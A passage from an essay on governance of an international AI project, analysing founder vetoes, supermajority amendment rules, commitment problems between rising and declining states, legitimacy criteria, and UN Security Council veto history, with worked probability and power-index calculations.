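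These results are not a forecast, because Gafni also finds that almost any reasonable rule can survive if members hold suitable expectations, and because real allies lose something by expelling each other. But in one extension, he compares ruling groups of different sizes and finds that the stable ones get smaller as members gain more from exploiting existing resources and less from making correct decisions together. This is worrying for an AI project because a very capable AI system would be an unusually valuable resource to exploit.

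### Nine approvers, capture and deadlock

The trade-off between capture and deadlock is easier to see with numbers. The ones here are an illustration, not estimates. Suppose a hostile faction tries to rewrite the authorization rule and captures each of the nine approvers with probability 0.1. Separately, when a justified change comes up, each approver refuses it with probability 0.2. If all these events are independent and k approvals are needed, then:

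- capture has probability Σ C(9, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁹⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 9
- blockage has probability Σ C(9, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8⁹⁻ʲ, summed from j = 10 − k to 9

C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j approvers out of nine. Under 9-of-9, the chance of capture is one in a billion, but the chance that the founders block a justified change is 87 per cent. Under 6-of-9, those chances are about 0.006 per cent and 8.6 per cent. On these numbers, unanimity looks like the worse rule. If capture attempts and justified changes were equally common, 9-of-9 would be better than 6-of-9 only if a capture did about 12,000 times as much harm as a blocked change.

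That conclusion depends almost entirely on the governments deciding independently. Suppose that capturing or persuading one government secures six votes, including its own, while the other three governments still decide independently. The probability of capture under 6-of-9 then rises to about 10 per cent.

| Approvals needed | Capture, if independent | Blockage, if independent | Capture, with a bloc of six | Blockage, with a bloc of six |
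|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% | 10% | 20% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.006% | 8.6% | 10% | 20% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 26% | 2.7% | 21% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.000008% | 56% | 0.28% | 28% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 87% | 0.01% | 59% |

With the bloc, 9-of-9 beats 6-of-9 even if a capture is only about four times as harmful as a blocked change. But 7-of-9 may be the better choice, because it needs one vote from outside the bloc. Compared with 6-of-9, this cuts the risk of capture to 2.7 per cent and raises the risk of blockage by less than a percentage point. The founders should therefore worry less about the exact fraction than about whether the number of votes required exceeds the largest group that could be cast together. Five of the nine states already share sensitive intelligence. If six governments had bought approval software from the same supplier, a flaw in it would have much the same effect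 as an alliance.

The probability of capture also depends on the voting rule. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2000) shows that an outsider who offers incentives to a committee can manipulate its vote at no cost. For example, the outsider could promise each member a large payment if its vote proves decisive and a trivial one otherwise. If every member expects the others to comply, no single vote is decisive, and the outsider never owes the large payments. Under 9-of-9 every vote is decisive, so the outsider would have to pay all nine members. Models that assume a fixed probability of capture miss this advantage of unanimity.

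Like capture, deadlock is unlikely to follow fixed, independent odds. A government that refuses a change to keep its own veto will refuse every time, whereas one that refuses at random this year might accept the change next year.

Growth in membership also changes how likely amendments are to pass. Dixon and Holden (2009) argue in *Amending the Constitution* that the American Constitution has become harder to amend because the bodies that vote on amendments have grown while the required fractions have stayed the same. If each member is equally likely to support or oppose a change, at least six of nine members will support it 25 per cent of the time, but at least twenty-seven of forty will do so only 1.9 per cent of the time. The share of members in favour varies less in a larger group, so an evenly contested proposal seldom reaches two-thirds. If each member supports a change with probability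 0.8, the same growth reduces the chance that it is blocked from 8.6 to 1.9 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, a forty-member project would therefore be more likely than a nine-member one to adopt changes with broad support and less likely to adopt divisive ones, which would probably include removing the founders' vetoes.

Independent voters can also cause paralysis. *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules* (2026) models a polarised parliament in which no party has two-thirds of the seats. Above a certain number of independent legislators, a two-thirds majority becomes extremely unlikely and the parliament approves almost nothing. Independent voters can therefore make a shared rule very hard to change, even though they protect it from capture.

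### Supermajorities as commitment with flexibility

A supermajority rule, which requires well over half the votes, can protect a group from its own later temptations. *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility* (Dal Bó 2006) applies this idea to a standard problem in monetary policy. A government that promises low inflation has an incentive to break its promise once people have set wages and prices based on it, but it also needs some freedom to respond to unexpected shocks. An earlier proposal was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Dal Bó shows that a committee with a well-chosen supermajority rule can behave like that banker, because the rule favours the status quo without making change impossible.

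A working-paper version, *Supermajority Voting Rules* (2002), adds an account of how such rules arise. If members choose the threshold by simple majority, they adopt the mix of commitment and flexibility that the median member prefers. This may be why constitutions usually require a supermajority for amendment.

The founders of an AI project might want similar protection against themselves. In a military crisis, five governments might want to drop the approval requirement so that they could use the AI at once. A 6-of-9 rule would stop them but still let six members correct an obsolete definition. This works as long as good reasons for a change persuade more members than bad ones do, which is plausible for technical corrections but much less so for a redistribution of power. The Dutch, for example, might reject even an excellent case for ending their veto. Dal Bó's committee members are also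 a random sample, whereas the founders chose themselves because of what they controlled.

How long a supermajority requirement preserves an old rule depends on how far opinion moves. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* has an example with seven members spread along a line from point 1 to point 7. If an amendment needs five votes, members cannot change a provision between points 3 and 5, because at least three of them would oppose a move in either direction. If it needs six votes, the protected range runs from 2 to 6.

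Suppose a provision starts at point 4 and every member's preference then drifts equally far to the right. The provision stays in place until the drift exceeds one point under the five-vote rule, two points under the six-vote rule, and three points under unanimity. Each additional required vote therefore keeps the founders' arrangement in place longer after its support has moved away. Requiring more votes also changes whose consent matters. Kwiek finds in *Conclave* that when a committee repeats a vote until it reaches a supermajority, the power to select the outcome moves from the median voter to more extreme ones.

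The case for a high threshold is stronger when members cannot reverse a decision. In *Brexit Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, Moldovanu and Rosar compare ways of deciding whether to leave a union permanently. Supermajority voting does better than simple majority voting, but if the required supermajority is too small, the group may still leave quickly when it should never leave. Requiring majorities in two consecutive periods avoids this without a finely tuned threshold. Abolishing an authorization rule could be irreversible, because whoever gained control of the AI might prevent members from restoring it. Adding a tenth approver would usually be easier to reverse, unless the newcomer received a veto over its own removal.

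### Conditions a fair amendment rule might meet

Another approach starts from principles that members could accept in advance. *In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020) derives both a voting rule and a way to amend it from a short list of axioms. The group starts with simple majority, the lowest threshold at which two incompatible proposals cannot both pass. The most important axiom for amendment is "posterior consistency", which the paper describes as a rule against hypocrisy. It requires a change to the threshold to pass under the new threshold as well as the old one, so the change always needs the higher of the two.

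Suppose three of the nine founders want a threshold of five, two want six, two want seven and two want nine. If they start at five, six members support raising it to six, which is enough. Only four want seven or more, so the threshold goes no higher. But if they start at nine, the two who want nine can keep it there. The axiom is fair in that it applies equally to everyone, but the final threshold still depends on the initial one.

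Under posterior consistency, if twenty-one of the forty members could amend the authorization rule, they could not lock it in by raising the threshold to forty, because that change would itself take forty votes. However, they could expel the other nineteen and then pass the change unanimously. Abramowitz and colleagues assume a fixed set of members and acknowledge that a real community has to decide who belongs to it. An international project that protected its threshold this way would also need a similar safeguard on changes to its membership.

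*How to Amend a Constitution?* (2021), by the same three researchers, warns that too much entrenchment can be destabilising, because people may see the rules as less legitimate and revolt. It defines a revolution as a change that would pass under the proposed rule but not under the existing one. In the example that starts at nine, seven founders want a threshold of seven or lower, so a move to 7-of-9 would be a revolution. The seven might carry it out by leaving and starting a new project, if they could take enough of the models and computing power with them.

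Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) also count a losing member as accepting a decision if the threshold it prefers would have produced the same result. They show that the proposed amendment procedures can in some circumstances lead every member to accept a decision in this sense. But this requires members to judge thresholds without regard to what they stand to gain or lose, which a founder whose influence rests on its veto will find difficult.

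### Promises between rising and declining states

The voting models assume that members will respect the result of a vote, but states may not. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains how two states that understand each other perfectly can fail to keep a bargain that both would prefer to a fight. The stronger state expects to decline, and the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. The declining state may therefore attack now, mainly because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than because it fears a future attack.

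In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². The terms p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give the next period relative to the present one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of conflict. If war destroys a fraction d of whatever is at stake and both states are very patient, bargaining breaks down when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of victory. Suppose this chance will rise from 30 to 70 per cent and war would destroy a fifth of the value. The declining state can expect 56 per cent of the original value if it fights now. If it waits, the rising state can demand 56 per cent and leave it with 44. Both would prefer a permanent 60–40 split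 in the declining state's favour to a war now. But once the rising state is stronger, it can get more than 40 per cent by fighting, so it will not keep to the split.

A permanent veto is meant to make such a split last. The state that expects to decline values it most, which is why the Dutch would want one in exchange for their current hold over chipmaking. A state that expects to rise will concede less, or sign and later look for ways around the veto. Members of a joint project have alternatives short of war, such as refusing to join, withholding equipment or leaving to build AI alone, but these create the same problem if they involve losses and one side finds them more attractive over time.

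Adjusting votes to power, perhaps with a formula based on computing capacity or economic output, gives rising states less reason to break the agreement. It also removes what declining states hoped to gain from the agreement, because their votes would shrink along with their power. If the formula tracks power closely, they lose much the same influence as they would if rising states broke the agreement later. A Dutch government that expected to lose most of its votes in ten years would have good reason to use its leverage before then.

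Gradual adjustment could help, since Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when the shift in any one period is larger than what the two sides save by avoiding a fight. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, as in the example, a shift of 10 percentage points would not cause one, but a shift of 40 would. But voting power can jump even when vote shares change slowly. Under a two-thirds rule with 100 votes, a state that goes from 33 votes to 34 gains the power to block any amendment. Powell describes a similar jump when two states bargain over territory with a mountain pass, where a small concession can sharply change the balance. In a historical case Fearon gives, Finland refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to extract more concessions.

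Fearon also points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, since this makes an attack on it less likely. In a joint project, a rising member could place new data centres in declining members' territory. The declining members would then hold something of value even after their votes had shrunk.

AI could make the problem worse by shifting power unusually fast. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to this case and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence. Nobody knows how large or rapid the shift would be, but an amendment rule that adjusts votes every ten years would help little if most of the shift happened in two years.

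An AI model that refused unapproved actions might supply the enforcement that states lack. If a rising state could not retrain or replace the model without Dutch approval, its promise to respect the Dutch veto would be credible. But the same restriction would lock in the veto, binding the rising state even after the Netherlands had lost everything that had justified the veto. If the rising state could retrain the model without approval, the Dutch would again be relying on its goodwill.

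### What happens when a vote fails

The voting models also assume that the existing rule stays in force whenever a proposal to change it fails. An AI authorization rule might instead lapse unless the founders renew it for each new AI model, as in the earlier example of Canada.

A high threshold would then protect anyone who wants the rule to end. If each of nine founders independently refused renewal with probability 0.2, a unanimous vote to renew would succeed 13 per cent of the time, and the rule would survive three successive changes of model about 0.2 per cent of the time. If six of the nine votes were enough, it would survive all three about 76 per cent of the time.

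## When an early distribution of power stops being legitimate

Voting models can show which rules survive, but not whether people should keep obeying them. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that no law binds people for longer than about a generation. His premise was that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy its produce but may not burden their successors. If a man could leave his debts attached to his land when he died, he could spend several generations' income from it in his own lifetime. Jefferson reasoned that since one man may not do this, a whole generation may not either. He compared two generations to two independent nations, because no higher authority can settle accounts between them.

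Jefferson calculated from a table of deaths that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. He rounded this to nineteen years and took it as the length of a generation. After that, he argued, most of the people who could have agreed to a law are gone, and enforcing it is "an act of force, and not of right". By this reckoning, the nine-founder rule would have expired a year before the twenty-year point in the running case. Longer lives would extend the term, to about thirty years if everyone lived to 82 and adults' ages were evenly spread.

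Jefferson expected the reply that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that repeal would be as good as expiry only if a majority could always get its way without obstruction, and that no government meets this condition. He pointed to unequal representation, factions that take over public councils, and representatives led astray by bribery and personal interest. In the running case, the rule's own amendment requirements obstruct the majority.

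Jefferson's argument that one generation cannot bind the next concerns a single people and its descendants, so it fits a treaty imperfectly. Japan in 2080 will be the same legal party that signed, even if everyone who signed the treaty is dead. But Jefferson compared later generations to independent nations. If a generation cannot bind its successors because they are like a foreign nation, the founding states can hardly bind actual foreign nations, even in the first year.

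### What the living owe the founders

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in February 1790, that the idea was a great one but did not altogether suit human affairs. He argued that a constitution that expired regularly would lose the respect that age brings. Each revision might create new factions, and a failure to agree in time could leave the country with no government. If ordinary laws expired too, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over whether to restore the old rights or redesign them.

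Jefferson argued that obstruction makes bad laws hard to repeal. Madison replied that the same obstruction makes good laws hard to renew. An authorization rule that lapses unless the founding states renew it has the same problem.

Madison also argued that the living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state, so they owe something in return for the improvements they inherit from the dead. A debt incurred to repel a conquest may benefit people not yet born, and nineteen years may be too short to repay it. Founders who had paid for a safe AI system and kept a dictator from controlling it could similarly argue that later members owe them something.

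But Madison held that the living should owe the dead no more than the dead had advanced to them, so a debt of this kind can be paid off. Forethought's draft treaty already gives members a share of the profits in proportion to their investment, so a perpetual veto would compensate the founders a second time, and indefinitely.

Madison argued that old laws bind people who never voted for them because those people tacitly assent, and he thought assent could be inferred where nobody positively dissents. He doubted that civil society could do without tacit assent, since even majority rule rests on an agreement that newborn citizens never made. This argument works well for a rule that members leave alone, but not once thirty-nine governments have voted to replace the rule and one has refused, because the thirty-nine have then positively dissented. A veto over amendment is therefore harder to defend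 by Madison's test once a member needs to use it.

### Binding oneself and binding others

A more modern defence of entrenchment is precommitment, in which people limit their own later choices for good reasons. The standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without swimming to his death. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy*, asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people now. His main answer, as Kis (2009) summarises it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that a group of people cannot act together until they have settled how to decide. If the procedure is always open to revision, they cannot decide anything else. Founders who make the procedure hard to change therefore give later generations an ability to act together that they would otherwise lack.

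Kis sets out several objections raised by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Choosing a procedure is different from disabling oneself, because a procedure need not exclude any particular outcome. Ulysses was sane when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and expected to be mad later, but a later majority that disagrees with the founders may be as sane as they were. If the worry is a short panic, a compulsory delay would address it and leave majority rule intact. The crew also had precise instructions, while judges must interpret abstract principles. A trained model would be more like the judges, since it would have to decide whether a new kind of action counted as a "deployment".

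Kis accepts these differences but thinks the defence can survive them. Even entirely rational people may bind themselves to one procedure because it is more likely than the alternatives to allow correct decisions. The nine founders would therefore have to show that requiring all nine to consent produces better decisions than requiring, say, twenty-seven votes out of forty. They might manage this for the early years, when they have most of the expertise, but they could not show in advance that it will still be true in 2080. Kis also assumes that everyone involved is public-spirited, which is probably too optimistic about governments with vetoes.

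Jon Elster, whose earlier work had made Ulysses the model for this discussion, came to doubt how well the story fits politics. In his *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to *Ulysses Unbound*, he recalls his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, objecting that politicians want to tie only other people's hands, not their own. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he points out that Ulysses also constrained others by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

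The nine founders would do some of each. In the running case, each founder holds a veto and is subject to those of eight other governments, while a newcomer is subject to all nine and holds none. The founders would therefore be restraining themselves, the United States considerably, but the thirty-one later members would be under a restraint that others designed. A ban on using the AI against any member would instead bind founders and newcomers equally.

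Entrenchment can also be defended without the Ulysses analogy of binding oneself in advance. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, argues that Claude's constitution is not really a constitution because Anthropic can rewrite it at will. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great, whose tolerant policies had no structure to preserve them after his death. This is a good argument against letting any one party amend the rule alone, but the founders would need a separate argument for letting any one party block amendments.

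### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to rule. They mean that officials are justified in making rules, and that others have moral reasons to comply, or at least not interfere, even when they disagree with a particular rule. They don't require these bodies to be fully just, because people disagree about what justice requires and because progress towards it needs working institutions.

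They presume an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, though not every such state has to agree. The institution must also be minimally acceptable morally, meaning it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. No feasible alternative may offer significantly greater benefits, once the costs of switching are counted. The institution must have integrity, meaning its conduct roughly matches its declared procedures and goals. Outsiders must be able to get information about it and contest the terms on which it is accountable, including who gets to hold it to account.

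| Part of the standard | The nine founders at the start | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing consent | Nine democracies sign; others, such as France and Brazil, have no say in the terms | The founders' signatures are fifty years old, and most members joined on terms they could not change |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Depends on what the project does | The same, but one founder can block an amendment needed to end an abuse |
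| Comparative benefit | Strong, if the likely alternative is control by one state | Weaker, if the forty members could run a workable council |
| Integrity | No record yet | Poor, if an arrangement that the founders called interim is still in place |
| Revisable accountability | The founders check one another, and outsiders have little hold on them | Fails, if only the nine can change who holds the project to account |

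*Buchanan and Keohane's criteria, applied to the running case.*

A state may sign a treaty without freely consenting to it. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily, since staying out would hurt it so much. Forethought's project would put even more pressure on states to join, because a country that trained frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade, and only members could buy the most advanced chips. If a state joined fifty years later, that would therefore be weak evidence that it accepted the founders' privileges. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the founding treaty, which would at least record whether they consent instead of leaving others to guess.

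A named list of nine founders fails the accountability test more clearly than any other. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, and that this can perpetuate its defects. Nine founders watching each other closely would have the same problem. Secrecy makes it worse, because Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, and an AI project has to keep its model weights secret. The project could still publish who vetoed what and why, and security would not justify a founder's refusal to do so.

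These criteria may be too lenient for a joint project that controls AI far more capable than anyone else's. Buchanan and Keohane rejected the stricter tests that philosophers apply to states partly because global institutions generally do not wield coercive power. Such a project might well be able to coerce, and people under its power could reasonably ask for more than the minimum.

### Four complaints and what new votes would cure

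People who call the founders' position illegitimate might be objecting to different things, and the usual proposal, to redistribute the votes, would fix only some of them.

One complaint is that outsiders never consented, which they can raise from the first day, whether or not anything changes later. New votes help governments that join, if they have a real choice about joining. They do nothing for people in countries that stay out, and little for the subjects of a dictatorship that joins, because its government's consent is not theirs. Buchanan and Keohane argue that such a government has no legitimacy to pass on.

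A different complaint is that the founders' share of the world's population or capability has shrunk. The natural remedy is to reallocate power, since the problem is how it is weighted. If the Dutch hold a veto because of lithography machines that nobody needs any longer, moving that power elsewhere removes the objection. The Dutch may be owed compensation for the loss, but Madison's reasoning implies a limit on how much.

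Suppose instead that a founder's regime or alliances have changed. A new formula would probably not reflect this, because a coup leaves a country's population and economic output much as they were. The members would need a way to suspend a government that no longer respects its citizens' rights, and someone other than its rivals to judge when that has happened. A change of alliance is a weaker reason for suspension. If Canada quarrels with the other eight but remains a democracy, its veto is inconvenient to them but no less legitimate, and the veto may have been intended to let a member block the others in just such a dispute.

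The last complaint is that founders use the veto for private gain. For example, New Zealand might block the repair of a fault in the model until the other members lowered their tariffs on its butter. Transferring the veto to Brazil would only change which country could make such demands. Requiring several refusals to block a decision would help more. So would requiring members to give public reasons, although governments can usually find a respectable reason for a selfish refusal. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) cites the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are dominated if someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. On this view, the other members have a grievance as soon as New Zealand holds the veto.

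### The founders' share of world population

The complaint about shrinking shares can be checked against population projections. The nine founders had about 770 million people in 2025, or 9.3 per cent of a world population of 8.2 billion. Under the UN's latest medium projection, from its 2024 revision, they would have roughly 790 million in 2050 and 780 million in 2100. The world total would be 9.7 billion in 2050 and 10.2 billion in 2100, according to *Projections by countries*, from the French demographic institute INED. The founders' share would therefore fall to just over 8 per cent in 2050 and just under 8 per cent in 2100.

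This decline is fairly small and accounts for little of the founders' over-representation. In Forethought's draft they hold 67 per cent of the equity, which is about seven times their share of world population in 2025 and would be between eight and nine times their share in 2100. India has 1.48 billion people according to *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, nearly twice as many as all nine founders together. The case for allocating votes by population is therefore almost as strong at the signing as it would be at the end of the century.

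The changes within the group are larger. INED puts the population of the United States at 347 million in 2025 and 421 million in 2100, which would raise it from 45 per cent of the founders' combined population to over half. Voronoi's *Projected Population Change by Country (2025-2050)* (2026) projects population declines of 14.6 per cent in Japan and 12.6 per cent in South Korea between 2025 and 2050. Equal vetoes among the nine would match their populations less and less well, even if the group's total share hardly changed.

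Population projections this far ahead are also uncertain. Two American economists expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion in 2056, whereas the UN expects 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). The economists find fertility falling quickly in poor countries as well as rich ones. If they are right, the founders' share might fall by less than the UN figures imply, or not at all.

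Even an exact population forecast would not settle who should have a vote. Governments cast the votes in a treaty organisation, so if votes were weighted by population, a government that its people cannot remove would cast millions of votes on behalf of people who never chose it. Buchanan and Keohane reject global democracy as a present test of legitimacy partly for this reason, and partly because there is no worldwide public that debates common questions. Population also leaves out what each country contributes and what it stands to lose. New Zealand's population of 5 million is a poor reason to give it a veto, but its people could be harmed as badly by a misused AI as anyone else. Population figures are better evidence that a distribution of power needs a justification than of what the right distribution would be.

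### The only feasible check on a single state

Forethought justifies its unrepresentative group mainly on the grounds that one country might otherwise make every decision. It also gives two reasons to trust a coalition of democracies. Each member will fear being disempowered by the others and will demand safeguards. And because few democratic leaders want to be dictators, the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

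This is a serious argument, and Buchanan and Keohane's account allows for it. They say an institution may be legitimate despite failing one or two of their substantive tests if there is no feasible alternative, having no institution would be bad enough, and it has the resources and political will to correct its fault. At the start, the nine founders could plausibly meet the first two conditions.

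However, the argument about the median leader supports group decisions, not individual vetoes. Under majority rule, the median leader matters most, but if every founder can veto amendments, the least cooperative leader decides whether reform happens. Suppose each of the nine founders has an independent 10 per cent chance of having an authoritarian leader at a given time. The chance that a majority do is about 0.09 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 61 per cent. To restrain the United States, the other founders need to be able to stop it from using the AI or rewriting the rule alone, but that does not require giving a single state such as New Zealand the power to block all the others.

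A permanent veto also undermines the third of Buchanan and Keohane's conditions. An institution can hardly claim to be willing to correct itself if any one of the beneficiaries can block the correction. A founder also cannot keep citing the lack of a feasible alternative if it has vetoed every alternative the others proposed. Rost describes a related demand in fiduciary theory, which holds that an authority, like a trustee, may govern people who did not choose it if it acts in their interest and the arrangement stays revocable. The nine could present themselves as trustees for the rest of the world in the dangerous early years, but if nobody could dismiss them, their position would be hard to distinguish from an owner's.

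Defenders of permanent vetoes argue that a single state may be as dangerous in 2080 as in 2030, and that it could wait for the others' vetoes to expire. These arguments justify keeping some check for as long as the danger lasts, but not leaving it with the same nine governments. By 2080 a council drawn from the forty members might be able to take over the check, and if the old rule stayed in force until the council was ready, there would be no gap to exploit.

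The other reply is that a founder such as the Netherlands might refuse to sign without a permanent veto, so the project might not be feasible without one. If so, it might be right to sign. But this would show only that the other founders had good reason to make the promise in 2030. The people living under the rule two generations later, most of whose governments had no part in the bargain, would owe the Dutch at most fair compensation for ending the veto.

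## Founding vetoes in international organizations

Governments have often struck the kind of bargain the Dutch might demand, in which some states join only if they receive special rights. The United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty all gave particular members such rights. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, let each of the thirteen states block any amendment. In all five cases, membership or power later shifted and other members wanted different terms. These cases show how governments behave when one of them can block a change. Because people applied the rules, they don't show how a trained model would behave.

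### How five states got the UN veto

The UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, gave almost every member a veto. Its decisions needed the agreement of every member present, which meant up to 15 vetoes in its Council and 58 in its Assembly, according to *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James 2023). After invading Manchuria in 1931, Japan vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion and then left the League. Wartime planners concluded that the League had too many vetoes, but also that it had suffered from the absence of the United States.

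They therefore reserved the veto for the permanent members of a new Security Council. James argues that American, British and Soviet leaders all wanted a veto and disagreed mainly over whether a state should be able to use it in its own disputes. The Soviet Union insisted that it should, because it expected to have no friends on the Council, whereas the Americans and British expected to have many. At Yalta in February 1945, they agreed that a party to a dispute would have to abstain only on votes about settling it peacefully. The Soviet Union had pushed hardest for the veto, but the others also came to value it. Decades later, the United States repeatedly vetoed resolutions for a ceasefire in Gaza, as Dawn's *‘Privilege for none’* (2026) notes.

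Smaller states opposed the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring. Herbert Evatt of Australia proposed requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion, so that no state could block one alone. Tom Connally, an American senator, responded by tearing up a copy of the draft and telling the delegates that they could go home and report having done the same. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

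The founders of the UN were much more certain to create a Security Council veto than to give it to the five states that received it. *Research note on the UN Charter*, a preliminary study by Van der Merwe and Hadshar for Forethought, calls the veto close to inevitable but France's inclusion highly contingent. James thinks that no UN could have existed without vetoes for at least the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Roosevelt had considered Brazil for a permanent seat, which carried a veto, and France at first signalled that it would not take one. Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence, and the American secretary of state urged France to reconsider. A French diplomat also advised Paris that a veto could keep the Council out of France's own affairs. When France accepted, the smaller states lost a possible champion.

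France still has the UN Security Council veto it gained eighty-one years ago. An AI project's list of founders might depend just as much on a few months of diplomacy, and a veto over amendments would preserve that list even if no one could still justify it.

The permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its substantive decisions, amendments to the UN Charter, and the admission of new members, which the Council has to recommend. When the smaller states asked who would decide whether a question was procedural, and so exempt from the veto, the great powers answered that the veto would apply to that decision too. The founders of an AI project could similarly claim a veto over decisions about what counts as "deployment".

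### A promised review that never took place

Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter (*Chapter XVIII*), an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the members, currently 129 of 193, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A permanent member can therefore stop an amendment by not ratifying it, even without voting against it.

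The smaller states accepted the veto in return for a promised review of the Charter. The American delegate John Foster Dulles acknowledged that the San Francisco conference would not have accepted the Charter without that promise, according to *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026). Article 109 lets two-thirds of the Assembly and a set number of Council members call a review conference, and no permanent member can veto the call. If no conference had been held by the Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, a proposal to call one would go on the agenda automatically, and a simple majority of the Assembly with any seven of the eleven Council members could then approve it.

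The UN General Assembly voted in 1955 to hold a conference to review the Charter, and the Security Council agreed, although the Soviet Union voted against it (Ryan 2026, *Reviewing the UN Charter*). But the resolution said only that the conference should take place "at an appropriate time" and left a committee to propose the date. According to *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (Bellion-Jourdan 2026), the committee kept recommending delay, the Assembly kept agreeing, and the committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s. The review therefore failed even though no state had vetoed it.

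Forethought's draft treaty at least sets a deadline for its review, but like Article 109 of the UN Charter, it lets the founders reject the result. Even if a UN conference had recommended abolishing the veto in 1956, any permanent member could have blocked the change by refusing to ratify it.

### What enlarging the Council changed

The UN began with 51 members, and decolonisation brought in dozens more. In December 1963, the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all five permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965. Ryan suggests that the weight of the newly independent states changed the permanent members' calculations. In the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Charter Amendments*, the argument put to senators was that the change would bring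 the Council into balance with the larger membership.

The enlargement of the Security Council left the veto unchanged. However, it raised the number of votes needed to pass a resolution from seven to nine, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. The five permanent members now needed four elected members to join them instead of two.

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed a way to measure such changes. In their method, members join a coalition one at a time, and the member whose arrival first gives the coalition enough votes is pivotal. Each member's power is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

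A resolution now needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. An elected member is pivotal only if it arrives ninth and all five permanent members are among the first eight. The chance that the first eight include all five is C(8, 5) / C(15, 5) = 56 / 3,003, or 1.86 per cent, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. The ten elected members therefore share 1.86 per cent of the power equally, and the permanent members share the other 98.14 per cent. Before 1965, six elected members shared C(6, 5) / C(11, 5) = 6 / 462, or 1.30 per cent. The enlargement gave elected members slightly more power as a group but less each. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* notes that a permanent member went from having 91 times as much power as an elected one to 105 times as much.

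The same method works for the ratification of Charter amendments and for the running case.

| Decision | Each veto holder | Each other member | All veto holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council resolution, before 1965 | 19.7% | 0.22% | 98.7% |
| Council resolution, since 1965 | 19.6% | 0.19% | 98.1% |
| Charter amendment, 51 members | 18.0% | 0.22% | 89.9% |
| Charter amendment, 193 members | 17.5% | 0.07% | 87.5% |
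| Authorization rule amendment, forty members | 11.0% | 0.04% | 98.9% |

*Shapley–Shubik shares. The last row assumes that an amendment needs twenty-seven votes, including those of all nine founders.*

The UN's membership almost quadrupled, but the permanent members' share of power over amendments fell by only about two and a half percentage points. Admitting more states to an AI project would likewise do little to dilute its founders' veto power.

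Other measures make the Council look less unequal. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe 2026) compares the ratio of a permanent member's power to an elected member's on three indices. It is roughly 100 to 1 on the Shapley–Shubik index, about 10 to 1 on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 to 1 on the Deegan–Packel index. The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given member left, and there are 848 of these for a permanent member and 84 for an elected one. The Deegan–Packel index uses only winning coalitions that need every one of their members, each of which contains all five permanent members and four of the ten elected ones. These indices also ignore alliances, so none of them predicts how often France will get the outcome it wants. The choice of index doesn't affect lock-in, because the rule lets any one permanent member block an amendment.

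### Changes that needed no amendment

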